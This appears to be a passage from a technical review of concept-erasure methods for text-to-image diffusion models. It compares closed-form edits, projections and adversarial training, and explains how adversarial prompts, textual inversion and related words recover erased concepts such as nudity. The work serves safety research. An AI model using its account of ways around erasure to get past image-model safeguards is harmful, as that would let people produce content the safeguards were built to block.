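A safeguard such as SAFREE runs alongside the image model, so anyone who has downloaded the model can remove the safeguard by deleting a few lines of code. Changes to the model's own weights are harder to bypass, as Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The cross-attention layers are a natural place for such changes. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt can only affect the picture through these layers, and because their keys and values are linear functions of the prompt embedding, an engineer can solve for new key and value matrices directly instead of training them. These matrices make up only 2.23 per cent of the weights in the network that predicts the noise. The approach applies to any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear maps, according to *Concept Removal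 for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

### Solving for new keys and values

The best-known edit of this kind is Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. The user supplies a set E of concepts to erase and a set P of concepts to preserve. Each erased concept c_i has a replacement c_i*, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. If W_old is the original matrix for a layer's keys or values, UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimises

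Σ_E ‖Wc_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum is small if each erased concept now produces the key or value of its replacement. The second is small if the preserved concepts produce what they did before. The solution takes three steps:

1. Set the derivative with respect to W to zero: Σ_E (Wc_i − W_old c_i*)c_iᵀ + Σ_P (Wc_j − W_old c_j)c_jᵀ = 0.
2. Move the terms with W to one side: W(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ) = W_old(Σ_E c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ).
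3. Multiply by the inverse of the bracket on the left: W = W_old(Σ_E c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the listed concepts span all 768 dimensions. Gandikota and colleagues guarantee this by also preserving a vector along each coordinate axis. This adds a multiple of the identity matrix to both brackets and discourages large changes in any direction.

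For a two-dimensional example, let W_old be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The edit should send the erased concept (1, 0) to (0, 1) and preserve (0.6, 0.8). These two vectors already span the plane, so the extra terms are unnecessary. The first bracket in step 3 has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (1.48, 0.64), and the second has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives a W with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), which satisfies both conditions exactly.

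The new matrix sends a neighbouring concept at (0.8, 0.6), which is on neither list, to (0.45, 0.95). This distorts the neighbour, yet leaves more than half of its original component along the erased concept. The replacement concept at (0, 1), which was not listed as a concept to preserve, moves to (0.75, 0.25), mostly along the erased direction. The extra coordinate terms would reduce such side effects, but the matrix would then meet the two conditions only approximately.

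The formula is easier to interpret with one erased concept c and no preserved concepts except the coordinate axes, weighted by a small number λ. The edited matrix then treats any vector x as

Wx = W_old[x + (cᵀx)/(cᵀc + λ) × (c* − c)]

When λ is close to zero, UCE removes the component of x along c and adds the same multiple of the replacement. It therefore combines a projection with a substitution, and how far it moves a harmless concept depends on how much that concept overlaps with c.

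In step 3, the two brackets contain only prompt embeddings, so they are the same for every layer. Editing all the layers with UCE therefore has the same effect as multiplying every vector of the prompt embedding by one fixed matrix and leaving the generator unchanged. The edit is harder to remove than SAFREE's, but it is no more powerful than a linear edit to the prompt embedding. If the fixed matrix is invertible, which it almost always is, some other embedding will produce exactly the keys and values that the erased concept produced before the edit. In the example, that embedding is (−1/3, 4/3), which W sends to (1, 0).

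UCE works well on ordinary prompts. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion one at a time, without listing any objects to preserve. An image classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2 to 2.6 per cent on average, and from 73.8 to 8.4 per cent for churches. Its accuracy on the other nine objects stayed about the same, at 79.8 per cent. With ESD, which fine-tunes the generator, accuracy fell to 12.6 per cent on the erased object and 63.2 per cent on the others. But the ten objects included a church, a golf ball, a parachute and a French horn, which have little in common, so the test could not reveal much damage to closely related concepts.

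The limits were clearer with artists. Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest. Erasing 100 lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions only from 31.3 to 30.1, but erasing 500 lowered it to 21.1 and raised the FID from 14.5 to 72.4. Five hundred names can span up to 500 of the 768 dimensions, which leaves little of the space undisturbed. When they erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to keep artists on neither list almost unchanged.

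### Erasing the embeddings that bring a concept back

Gong and colleagues developed RECE to deal with embeddings like (−1/3, 4/3). After a first UCE edit, RECE solves another least-squares problem to find the embedding whose keys and values in the edited model are closest to the erased concept's original ones. When the erased concept was nudity, this embedding made the edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce nude images again, although the word "nudity" now produced landscapes and other unrelated images. RECE then erases the new embedding as another unwanted concept and repeats the process.

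Each round risks more damage. In the example, the vector (−1/3, 4/3) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the harmless replacement, (0, 1), so erasing it would change almost everything that resembles the replacement. The two-dimensional example exaggerates this, but Gong and colleagues found that erasing the embeddings directly made the model worse at drawing unrelated concepts. They therefore added a penalty on the length of the embedding. Erasing a vector of length zero would change nothing, so erasing shorter vectors should do less harm. They stopped after three rounds because the fourth embedding for nudity no longer produced nude images, and erasing it would only have degraded the model.

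The table compares the two methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The FID here compares pictures for ordinary captions with those from the unedited model.

| Model | Exposed body parts detected on I2P | CLIP score on ordinary captions | FID from unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 646 | 31.33 | – |
| UCE | 186 | 31.26 | 1.82 |
| RECE | 66 | 30.95 | 2.82 |

RECE removed much more nudity than UCE for a small loss in quality, and the whole edit took 3.4 seconds. When used to remove Van Gogh's style, it changed pictures in that style more than UCE did (LPIPS 0.31 versus 0.25) and other artists' pictures slightly more (0.08 versus 0.05). Both methods remain vulnerable to prompts that an attacker optimises against the edited model.

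RECE also inherits the bias of the word it starts from. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the prompt "nudity", a detector found 89 female body parts and one male. After erasure, detections of female nudity on I2P fell by 96 per cent and detections of male nudity by 82 per cent. The later embeddings can't correct the bias because RECE derives them all from the first.

*Empty SPACE* (2026) also repeats UCE's closed-form update, but aims for a sparse matrix, in which many of the weights are zero.

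### Projecting the values

UCE changes what a concept maps to, while AdaVD removes part of each value vector during image generation. As Saha and colleagues describe it, AdaVD computes the unwanted concept's value vector at each prompt position and projects that direction out of the prompt's own value there, separately in each layer. Working with values rather than prompt embeddings matters because the linear map between them can change angles, so two concepts with perpendicular embeddings may have overlapping values, and vice versa. AdaVD measures the overlap in the vectors that the layer actually passes on, but it has no term that protects other concepts.

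PARSE, the method that Saha and colleagues built on their search for words that steer the generator alike, adds this protection. It sorts the text encoder's vocabulary into words to erase and words to retain, and converts both groups into value vectors. Let the columns of R be perpendicular directions of length one that span the retained values, and let E contain the directions to erase. PARSE first computes

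(I − RRᵀ)E

which removes from the erase directions everything that the retained concepts span. It makes the remaining directions perpendicular and gives them length one. If E′ is the result, the edit multiplies each value by I − E′E′ᵀ. A vector within the retained subspace has no component along E′, so the edit leaves it exactly as it was.

If (1, 0) from the earlier example is the concept to erase and (0.6, 0.8) is the one to retain, the method first subtracts from (1, 0) the part that lies along the retained direction, which is (0.36, 0.48). This leaves (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length one. Deleting that direction doesn't affect (0.6, 0.8). Because the method keeps whatever the unwanted concept shares with the retained ones, (1, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.48), which has 36 per cent of the original squared length.

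Saha and colleagues report that the retained group contains about 40,000 words on average. Values computed from vectors of 768 numbers can span at most 768 dimensions, and 40,000 unrestricted words would almost certainly span all of them, leaving nothing to erase. Since PARSE does erase concepts, the retained subspace it uses must be smaller than this description implies.

PARSE then uses textual inversion to find a token embedding that revives the concept, converts it into a value vector and scales the vector to length one. It removes the parts of the vector that lie in the retained and erased subspaces. If the remainder is longer than 0.6, PARSE adds its direction to the erased subspace. Otherwise it leaves the erased subspace unchanged, because most of the new vector's squared length lies in directions that are already erased or are retained for harmless concepts. PARSE repeats this process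 up to five times.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the protective step made the most difference for nudity. Adding it to the rest of PARSE improved the FID on ordinary captions from 15.20 to 14.24, almost the same as the unedited model's 14.23. For Van Gogh and garbage trucks, it improved the FID by only about 0.1. After PARSE erased garbage trucks, the model could still draw a tow truck, which it could not do after several competing methods. Indexing the vocabulary, which is done once, takes nearly five hours on several GPUs. The edit then takes about 11 minutes on one GPU.

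Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, protect a short list of close neighbours instead of most of the vocabulary. Their method, NLCE, searches a large pool of terms such as Wikipedia titles for concrete, well-known concepts that resemble the target. It then multiplies the key and value matrices by

I − βP_F + γP_N P_F

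P_F is a weighted projection onto the target's directions, P_N is a weighted projection onto the neighbours' directions, and β and γ are strengths between 0 and 1. The second term removes the target, and the third restores the part of it that the neighbours share. At full strength, this turns (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48) in the example, the same remainder that PARSE leaves. NLCE then tries to remove such remainders by finding the regions of the picture where the target still attracts attention and setting the generator's internal features there to zero.

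Shi and colleagues tested it on dog breeds, which are much more similar to one another than churches and golf balls are. The table shows recognition accuracy in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after one breed was erased. Before erasure, every figure was 100 per cent.

| Method | Bluetick erased: bluetick | Bluetick erased: other breeds | Chesapeake Bay retriever erased: that breed | Chesapeake Bay retriever erased: other breeds |
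|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0 | 56.7 | 4 | 49.1 |
| RECE | 0 | 73.3 | 0 | 61.5 |
| AdaVD | 0 | 60.8 | 0 | 60.7 |
| NLCE | 0 | 75.9 | 16 | 79.1 |

Each method lost at least a fifth of its accuracy on breeds that were not erasure targets. NLCE preserved the most accuracy on those breeds, but the erased retriever still appeared in 16 per cent of its images. The pattern was similar for flowers. When the target was the camellia, NLCE kept 84.2 per cent accuracy on other flowers and 12 per cent on camellias, whereas RECE kept 70.2 per cent and 0 per cent. Some of NLCE's success may come from its edits to regions of the image, so these results don't isolate the effect of the neighbour term.

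### Rotating the values

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that edits such as UCE fail because they change too many properties of the key and value matrices at once. To test this, they altered the matrices and prompted Stable Diffusion for a cat. Halving every weight hardly affected the picture. Rotating all the columns of a matrix together changed the cat into something else, and rotating each column independently ruined the image. They conclude that a concept depends mainly on the directions of the columns, and that image quality depends mainly on the angles between them. The evidence is suggestive at best, since it consists of a few pictures of one concept.

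Their method, OCE, therefore restricts the edit to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing any length or angle. If C₁ contains the concepts to erase, C* their replacements and C₀ the concepts to preserve, OCE starts from the problem of finding the orthogonal matrix P that minimises

‖PWC₁ − WC*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖²

This has a known solution. Compute M = (WC*)(WC₁)ᵀ + (WC₀)(WC₀)ᵀ, factor it into its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and set P = UVᵀ.

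Because P preserves angles, it usually can't meet both goals exactly. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but the desired results, (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), have a similarity of 0.8. The best compromise sends the erased concept to (−0.14, 0.99) and the preserved one to (0.71, 0.71), so both are slightly off target. With many concepts, more of these compromises are needed, so Sun and colleagues steer the whole subspace of erased concepts instead of matching each to its own replacement. In a test with 100 celebrities, this lowered recognition of the erased people from 7.6 to 3.4 per cent and raised recognition of the others from 91.4 to 94.4 per cent.

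The next table shows how often a face classifier recognised celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images. MACE trains a small add-on for each concept and then merges the add-ons into the model.

| Method | 10 erased: those erased | 10 erased: others | 100 erased: those erased | 100 erased: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| UCE | 2.5 | 90.9 | 58.7 | 76.8 |
| RECE | 0.3 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 21.8 |
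| MACE | 1.9 | 96.7 | 8.0 | 91.6 |
| OCE | 0.6 | 96.9 | 3.4 | 94.4 |

When the task was to erase 100 celebrities, UCE failed to erase more than half, and RECE erased them all but also erased most of the other celebrities. OCE avoided both problems and finished the edit in 4.3 seconds, while MACE needed half an hour. Sun and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, though the results for UCE and RECE fit what the formulas predict when many similar names have to fit in the same space.

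OCE's success counts against the idea that erasure requires deleting a subspace. OCE applies an orthogonal matrix, which is always invertible, so it deletes no information. A linear probe retrained on the new values could read the erased concept as well as before. The pictures change because the later layers rely on a cat's values pointing in a particular direction, and the edit turns them away from it.

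### What happens to neighbouring concepts

Two benchmarks measured side effects more systematically. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts with four kinds of close relationship:

- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of the same broader category, such as a goldfish and a guppy
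- things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon

They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, wrote at least ten prompts for each concept and generated ten images per prompt. The table shows the percentage of images that CLIP recognised correctly after each method erased "cat".

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tiger | Lynx | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
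| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 84 | 100 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 90 | 69 | 68 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 99 | 74 | 77 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 94 | 75 | 42 | 100 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 86 | 69 | 45 | 100 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 100 |

Receler removed cats and kittens most thoroughly, but it also cut recognition of tigers from 100 to 27 per cent. No method affected houses. Receler adds small trained layers after cross-attention rather than applying a linear projection, so its effect on tigers suggests that nonlinear edits also damage concepts that overlap with the target. The overlap doesn't make so large a loss inevitable, since ESD removed most cats and kittens while keeping recognition of tigers at 94 per cent. But ESD halved recognition of panthers, so it hadn't separated cats from related animals either.

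Erasing one artist without affecting similar ones was harder. Averaged over 15 erased artists, Receler reduced recognition of similar artists from 69.0 to 22.8 per cent. UCE kept it at 61.0 per cent but left recognition of the erased artists at 21.1 per cent. Pictures could also get worse while remaining recognisable. In 50 side-by-side comparisons of concepts that UCE should have left alone, 11 people mostly preferred the original model's pictures and saw fewer distortions in them.

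Amara and colleagues then tried to protect the neighbouring concepts. As they added animals such as the tiger and panther to the list of concepts to preserve, pictures of those animals improved, but cats gradually reappeared. Preserving a house, an elephant and a boat did not prevent the distortions. The evidence is a selection of pictures, but it is what we would expect from PARSE's geometry. If cats and tigers share directions, an edit that preserves those directions for tigers also preserves them for cats.

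Before working on PARSE, Shaswati Saha and Manas Gaur found broader side effects with two other colleagues in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025). They combined 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car". They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt.

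Every method also damaged concepts that should have been preserved. CLIP recognised them in 92.2 per cent of the unedited model's images, but in only 66.9 per cent after UCE, 57.6 per cent after RECE and 53.3 per cent after SPM, the most damaging method. The losses were greatest for concepts whose text embeddings were most similar to the erased one. This agrees with the formula for UCE, in which the size of the change depends on the overlap with the erased vector. But an average loss of a quarter or more is hard to reconcile with EraseBench, where houses were unaffected. The prompts may explain the difference, because erasing a phrase such as "blue couch" also affects what the phrase shares with other blue things. After that edit, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

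The same edits also failed to remove much of what they should have. After UCE erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other specific vehicles still produced a recognisable vehicle in 94.2 per cent of images, down from 95.7 per cent. The vector for "vehicle" evidently covers little of what makes the model draw a car. Erasing a concept's variants one after another, such as "red couch" and then "large couch", removed the concept more effectively than erasing them all at once.

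Attributes also moved from one object to another. Saha, Saha and colleagues wrote prompts that gave the erased object an attribute and then named a second object, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. In the unedited model, the second object wrongly took on the attribute in 35.0 per cent of images. After erasure, the rate was 52.1 per cent for UCE, 57.3 for RECE and 61.1 for SPM. In one example, the model stopped drawing a wooden bench but drew a wooden bird. Cross-attention maps showed that the influence of the word "wooden" had shifted from the bench to the bird. Erasing "bench" changes what that word contributes, but "wooden" keeps its own key and value, and with no bench in the picture it probably attaches to whatever object remains.

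## Why adversarial prompts still reach a removed concept

Most of the edits described so far work better on ordinary prompts than on adversarial ones, and a toy generator can show why. Suppose it takes a vector of two numbers and draws a church if either number is above 0.5. The usual words for a church use only the first number, so "church" is (0.9, 0) and "chapel" is (0.7, 0). An engineer who estimates a church subspace from these words will find the first coordinate axis, because both vectors lie on it. Deleting that axis turns both vectors into (0, 0), so neither word produces a church. But the deletion doesn't change (0, 0.8), so an adversarial prompt with that vector still produces one.

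The word vectors used to fit the edit cover the usual ways people ask for a church, but not every input that makes the generator produce one. Testing the edit on more of the usual words would not reveal this problem. A proof of linear guardedness would not reveal it either, because the proof applies only to the vectors used to fit the edit.

Real models have at least three kinds of alternative route:

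- **Related words outside the estimated subspace.** If "kirk", a Scottish word for a church, had the vector (0.2, 0.7) and the engineer's list left it out, the deletion would turn it into (0, 0.7), which still produces a church.
- **Vectors that no ordinary word occupies,** such as (0, 0.8). CLIP's vocabulary contains more than 40,000 token embeddings, but its text encoder will process any vector of 768 numbers. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, recovered concepts through such vectors after seven different erasure methods, and concluded that the concepts had been "remapped to new embeddings" rather than removed.
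- **Combinations of permitted concepts.** If "tower" and "bell" each had the vector (0, 0.4) and the model added them, the sum would be (0, 0.8). Petsiuk and Saenko (2024) showed that edits which act locally on one concept leave such compositions intact.

### How far an erasure spreads

Related words can respond quite differently to the same edit. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts for "nudity" with the noise it predicts for four related words. The prediction was similar for a near-synonym but very different for the other three words. They then erased "nudity" with ESD, which trains the generator to push its prediction away from the erased word. This greatly changed the prediction for the near-synonym but hardly changed the other three. They also used a benchmark of prompts that had all produced nudity in the original model, and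 20.4 per cent of these still did so after the erasure, without any adversarial changes.

Li and colleagues also derive a minimum for how far training moves the model's prediction for the erased word. If the prediction started at distance D from its replacement and ended within a smaller distance r, it must have moved by at least D − r. This follows from the triangle inequality, but it guarantees no minimum change for the word's synonyms.

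Li and colleagues push the generator away from an optimised vector instead of the word itself. They choose the vector so that the original model's prediction for it is close to both the original and edited models' predictions for "nudity". Adding this to ESD lowered the success rate of the unaltered prompts to 6.4 per cent, and that of the UnlearnDiff attack from 76.1 to 26.1 per cent. They describe the vector as approximating the semantic centre of the related words, but the formula for choosing it doesn't include any of the other words, so the improvement is not direct evidence of a centre. They also measured the distances only at the noisiest denoising step, before a picture has taken shape.

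In *SuMa*, Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) examined how close a vector must be to an erased one to stop working along with it. They used textual inversion to learn many token embeddings for each of five concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, all of which made the model draw the concept. They then erased one of these vectors with Concept Ablation, a method that trains the generator to treat a specific concept as a more general one, such as Grumpy Cat as an ordinary cat. The other vectors, whose cosine similarities to the erased one ranged from 0.6 to 1, stopped working too. But running textual inversion again on the edited model produced new vectors that restored the concept, and these had similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the old ones.

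The team repeated this cycle of erasing and searching, collecting one vector per round. They measured the cosine of the angle between each later vector and the subspace spanned by the earlier ones. With three earlier vectors, the average cosine rose above 0.6. In a separate test, the attack success rate was still 85.3 per cent after the team erased the first two vectors together, but fell to 3.2 per cent when they erased the first three.

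Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that a concept occupies a subspace, and that erasing this subspace disables any vector whose cosine with the subspace exceeds 0.6. Coverage is the square of this cosine, so the threshold is a coverage of only 36 per cent. Erasure by retraining can work at such low coverage because, unlike projection, it changes how the generator responds to similar vectors.

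The exact threshold could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, because none of the vectors had a similarity in that range. The rule is also incomplete. In another experiment, the team found a single vector with a similarity above 0.6 to all three recovered vectors, and erasing it disabled all three, but further searches still brought the concept back. Disabling every known vector is therefore not enough to remove a concept, even when those vectors are varied enough to have defeated earlier edits.

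### What remains after an edit

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, a different team from the one behind SAFER, tried to describe the remaining routes in words. They express a token embedding that restores the concept as a mix of existing ones:

v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_N v_N, with no α below zero

Here α_i is the weight of the token embedding v_i. The weights can't be negative because a list of things a concept contains is easier to interpret than a list that also subtracts things. After finding one mix, they project its direction out of every token embedding in the vocabulary, then look for another mix of the resulting embeddings. Repeating this gives a set of perpendicular directions that span what they call a residual subspace.

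If the first mix points along (1, 0) and "abbey" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the second mix can use only (0, 0.6). So even if "abbey" appears in both lists of words, the second refers only to the part of its vector that the first direction didn't cover.

Five directions were enough to restore most concepts in edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. After ESD erased churches, ordinary prompts produced a church in 9.3 per cent of attempts, and at least one of the five directions did so in 91.3 per cent. For Van Gogh's style, the rate rose from 5.8 to 81.0 per cent. Garbage trucks were harder to recover, and their rate rose from 4.0 to 31.3 per cent.

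The words with the largest weights were often recognisably related to the concept. For churches, they included "abbey", "mary" and "kirk". For Van Gogh, they included "vincent" and "gogh", but also "monet", "munch" and "oats", which suggests the fields he painted. In the model that rarely drew a garbage truck on request, the remaining mix contained "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill".

The words also differed between stronger and weaker edits. Chen and colleagues compared ESD and UCE with two other methods, Forget-Me-Not and SPM. Models edited with Forget-Me-Not and SPM still drew churches for more than 40 per cent of ordinary prompts, and "church" itself remained prominent among the words. With ESD and UCE, models drew churches for less than 10 per cent of ordinary prompts, and related religious words dominated. This fits the idea that an edit can block the obvious words and leave their associations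 in place.

This interpretation is limited because Chen and colleagues normally searched only the 5,000 vocabulary items most similar to the target concept, so related words were likely to appear whatever the model had retained. The lists also leave out most of each mix. Accounting for 90 per cent of the squared weights took 547 words for the first church direction and 668 for Van Gogh. Words such as "abbey" and "kirk" may therefore be good clues to what a direction means, but they would not reproduce it on their own.

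Repeated searches gave related but different subspaces. Chen and colleagues ran 18 searches for nudity in a model edited with ESD, using different sets of images and random starting points, and found 100 directions each time. The average overlap between two of these subspaces was 0.31 to 0.32, compared with 0.13 for random subspaces of the same size. They therefore say that the residual subspace is neither unique nor a complete representation of the concept. Random subspaces are also a weak baseline, because all the searches mixed the same kinds of words. Comparing the subspaces with ones built from random positive mixes of those words would show how much of the overlap comes from the concept itself.

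Most of these routes existed before the edits. Chen and colleagues put the recovered token embeddings into the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the embeddings produced the concept in 84 to 98 per cent of attempts, across three concepts and four erasure methods. In the toy generator, (0, 0.8) produces a church both before and after the edit.

Some edits may also create new routes. Nguyen and colleagues edited only the keys and values in cross-attention, then searched for vectors that restored a celebrity's face. The vectors they found worked in the edited model but not in the original. The vector (−1/3, 4/3) in the UCE example was also a new route. The team saw this only with celebrities, so inherited routes may be more common.

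### Projecting out what remains

If a residual subspace contains the remaining routes to a removed concept, deleting that subspace should block them. Chen and colleagues project the subspace out of every token embedding in the vocabulary. Unlike in SAFREE and similar methods, this happens before the text encoder, whose later layers can still combine the edited vectors nonlinearly.

The table shows attack success rates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the team erased each concept with UCE. RECE, which repeatedly erases the embeddings that bring a concept back, is the comparison method. For each column, the team ran a new search for five directions in the edited model.

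| Concept | UCE alone | RECE | UCE, 20 directions removed | UCE, 100 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 81.7 | 62.4 | 34.1 | 28.0 |
| Van Gogh | 98.3 | 84.4 | 29.4 | 14.3 |
| Church | 82.7 | 80.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Removing 20 directions made a large difference, and removing another 80 made a smaller one. The images got only slightly worse. With 20 directions removed for nudity, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 30.9 to 30.7 and the FID rose from 17.1 to 17.5.

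However, the searches behind these success rates used the same technique that had found the deleted directions. Removing 20 directions lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiff, which looks for sequences of existing words, only from 78.2 to 73.6 per cent for nudity, from 100 to 52.8 for Van Gogh and from 61.7 to 39.8 for churches.

Textual inversion was even harder to stop, because it can use any vector instead of a positive mix of words. In a model edited with ESD to remove nudity, its success rate was 85.1 per cent with no directions removed, 75.7 per cent with 100 removed and 18.1 per cent with 350 removed. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 30.1 to 29.6 with 100 directions removed and to 24.7 with 350. Getting the success rate below 10 per cent required removing 390 directions, more than half of the 768 dimensions. Even these results assume that the attacker can't switch off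 the projection, which the team also applied to each newly learned vector.

Side effects on similar concepts appeared earlier. With 20 directions removed for Van Gogh, the CLIP score for pictures in his style fell by 0.80, but it also fell by 0.49 for Monet and 0.44 for Picasso. The score for Cézanne rose by 0.42. With 60 images per painter, the individual changes are rough estimates.

Nguyen and colleagues needed to erase only three vectors, while Chen and colleagues had to delete hundreds of directions. This is partly because nudity is a broader concept than those in the first study, but the methods also differ. Retraining can change how the generator responds to an input, whereas a projection removes some inputs and leaves the response to the rest unchanged, so an attacker can search the dimensions that remain.

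### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses this difference. The developer searches for an input that restores the erased concept, trains the model not to respond to it, and repeats this on the updated model. In the toy generator, the developer could raise the threshold for the second number from 0.5 to 0.9. The vector (0, 0.8) would then no longer produce a church, but "tower", at (0, 0.4), would keep its meaning, whereas deleting the second coordinate would also remove the tower.

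Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, developed this approach into AdvUnlearn. At each round, training minimises

L_erase(θ, c′) + γ × average of ‖ε_θ(c_r) − ε_θ₀(c_r)‖²

Here θ stands for the model's current weights and θ₀ for the original ones. L_erase is ESD's erasure loss, applied to the latest adversarial prompt c′. The rest of the formula penalises any difference between the two models' noise predictions for harmless prompts c_r, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used 243 harmless prompts, after a language model had screened out any related to the erased concept.

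The next table shows why the harmless prompts matter. It gives the UnlearnDiff success rate for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the FID on ordinary captions.

| Training | Part retrained | Attack success rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | Image generator | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD on adversarial prompts | Image generator | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Image generator | 64.8 | 19.9 |
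| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Adversarial training on its own blocked many adversarial prompts but badly degraded ordinary images. Adding harmless prompts to the training restored most of the image quality but let some adversarial prompts work again. Retraining the text encoder instead of the generator gave a much better balance between blocking the concept and preserving image quality, though the CLIP score still fell from 0.311 to 0.290. Retraining the encoder probably worked better because every prompt written in words passes through it, so a change there can affect many adversarial prompts at once.

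Narrow concepts were easier to remove. AdvUnlearn lowered the success rate of UnlearnDiff attacks to 2 per cent for Van Gogh, compared with 36 per cent for ESD, and to 6 per cent for churches, compared with 60 per cent. It also produced better ordinary images than ESD. Retraining only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for objects and styles, but nudity required changes to more layers.

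But AdvUnlearn remained vulnerable to vectors outside the vocabulary. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, textual inversion restored the erased concept in 24 to 48 per cent of attempts, depending on the concept. Other teams found higher rates. Nguyen and colleagues measured 83 per cent for Van Gogh, compared with 28 per cent in Zhang's tests. The two teams used different prompts and image classifiers, which may explain some of the gap.

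STEREO was also designed to close these routes. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it runs textual inversion repeatedly on an edited model, collects the resulting vectors, and then erases them together from the original model. It pushes the generator's predictions away from the collected vectors without specifying a replacement.

SuMa, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, maps a narrow concept to more general versions of it. Textual inversion passes through these versions before it reaches the concept itself, so an early vector for Grumpy Cat might produce an ordinary cat. SuMa collects these early vectors and computes the subspace their keys and values span in each cross-attention layer. It then trains the layers to move the unwanted concept's keys and values into that subspace, and adds the Concept Ablation loss to redirect the generator's noise prediction.

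The table gives the team's results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects are an English springer spaniel, a garbage truck and a golf ball, erased one at a time.

| Method | Objects: textual inversion (%) | Objects: UnlearnDiff (%) | Objects: FID | Van Gogh: textual inversion (%) | Van Gogh: UnlearnDiff (%) | Van Gogh: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 74 | 17.0 | 86 | 82 | 17.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 78 | 67 | 19.3 | 79 | 74 | 18.0 |
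| AdvUnlearn | 76 | 18 | 18.5 | 83 | 3 | 17.7 |
| STEREO | 5 | 5 | 27.3 | 0 | 0 | 28.0 |
| SuMa | 12 | 8 | 18.3 | 5 | 7 | 17.2 |

SuMa blocked nearly as many routes to the removed concept as STEREO, with far less damage to ordinary images. Its results depended heavily on the choice of reference vectors towards which it moved the concept. Taking these vectors from slightly later in textual inversion, where they were closer to the unwanted concept, raised the textual inversion success rate for the objects from 12 to 56 per cent but improved the FID from 18.3 to 17.3. Closer reference vectors require smaller changes to the model but can leave the concept recognisable.

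Changing the keys and values alone was not enough to remove Van Gogh. Adversarial prompts succeeded 76 per cent of the time without the Concept Ablation loss, compared with 5 per cent with it. SuMa also has trouble with nudity, because even the early vectors produce it, so there is no general version to redirect it to.

STEREO probably damages image quality less than Nguyen and colleagues found. In their reimplementation of the method, erasing Van Gogh raised the FID by 11 points. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reported an increase of about 2 points for the same concept, from 14.1 to 16.2. For nudity, Li and colleagues reported a rise from 16.7 to 18.3. STEREO still reduces image quality, but these two results suggest that the loss is moderate.

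STEREO's protection also depends on the type of attack. In Yin and colleagues' tests with nudity, textual inversion succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time against STEREO, compared with 57.8 per cent against AdvUnlearn. But UnlearnDiff and P4D, which optimise several positions in the prompt, each succeeded about 30 per cent of the time against STEREO. Li and colleagues found rates of 14.1 per cent for UnlearnDiff and 45.8 per cent for P4D.

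These results count against a claim by Nguyen and colleagues that the vectors found by textual inversion cover the routes UnlearnDiff uses. The claim held for their narrow concepts, where erasing three vectors lowered UnlearnDiff's success rate to 1.5 per cent. For nudity, though, many combinations could still reach the concept after the routes that use a single new vector were blocked.

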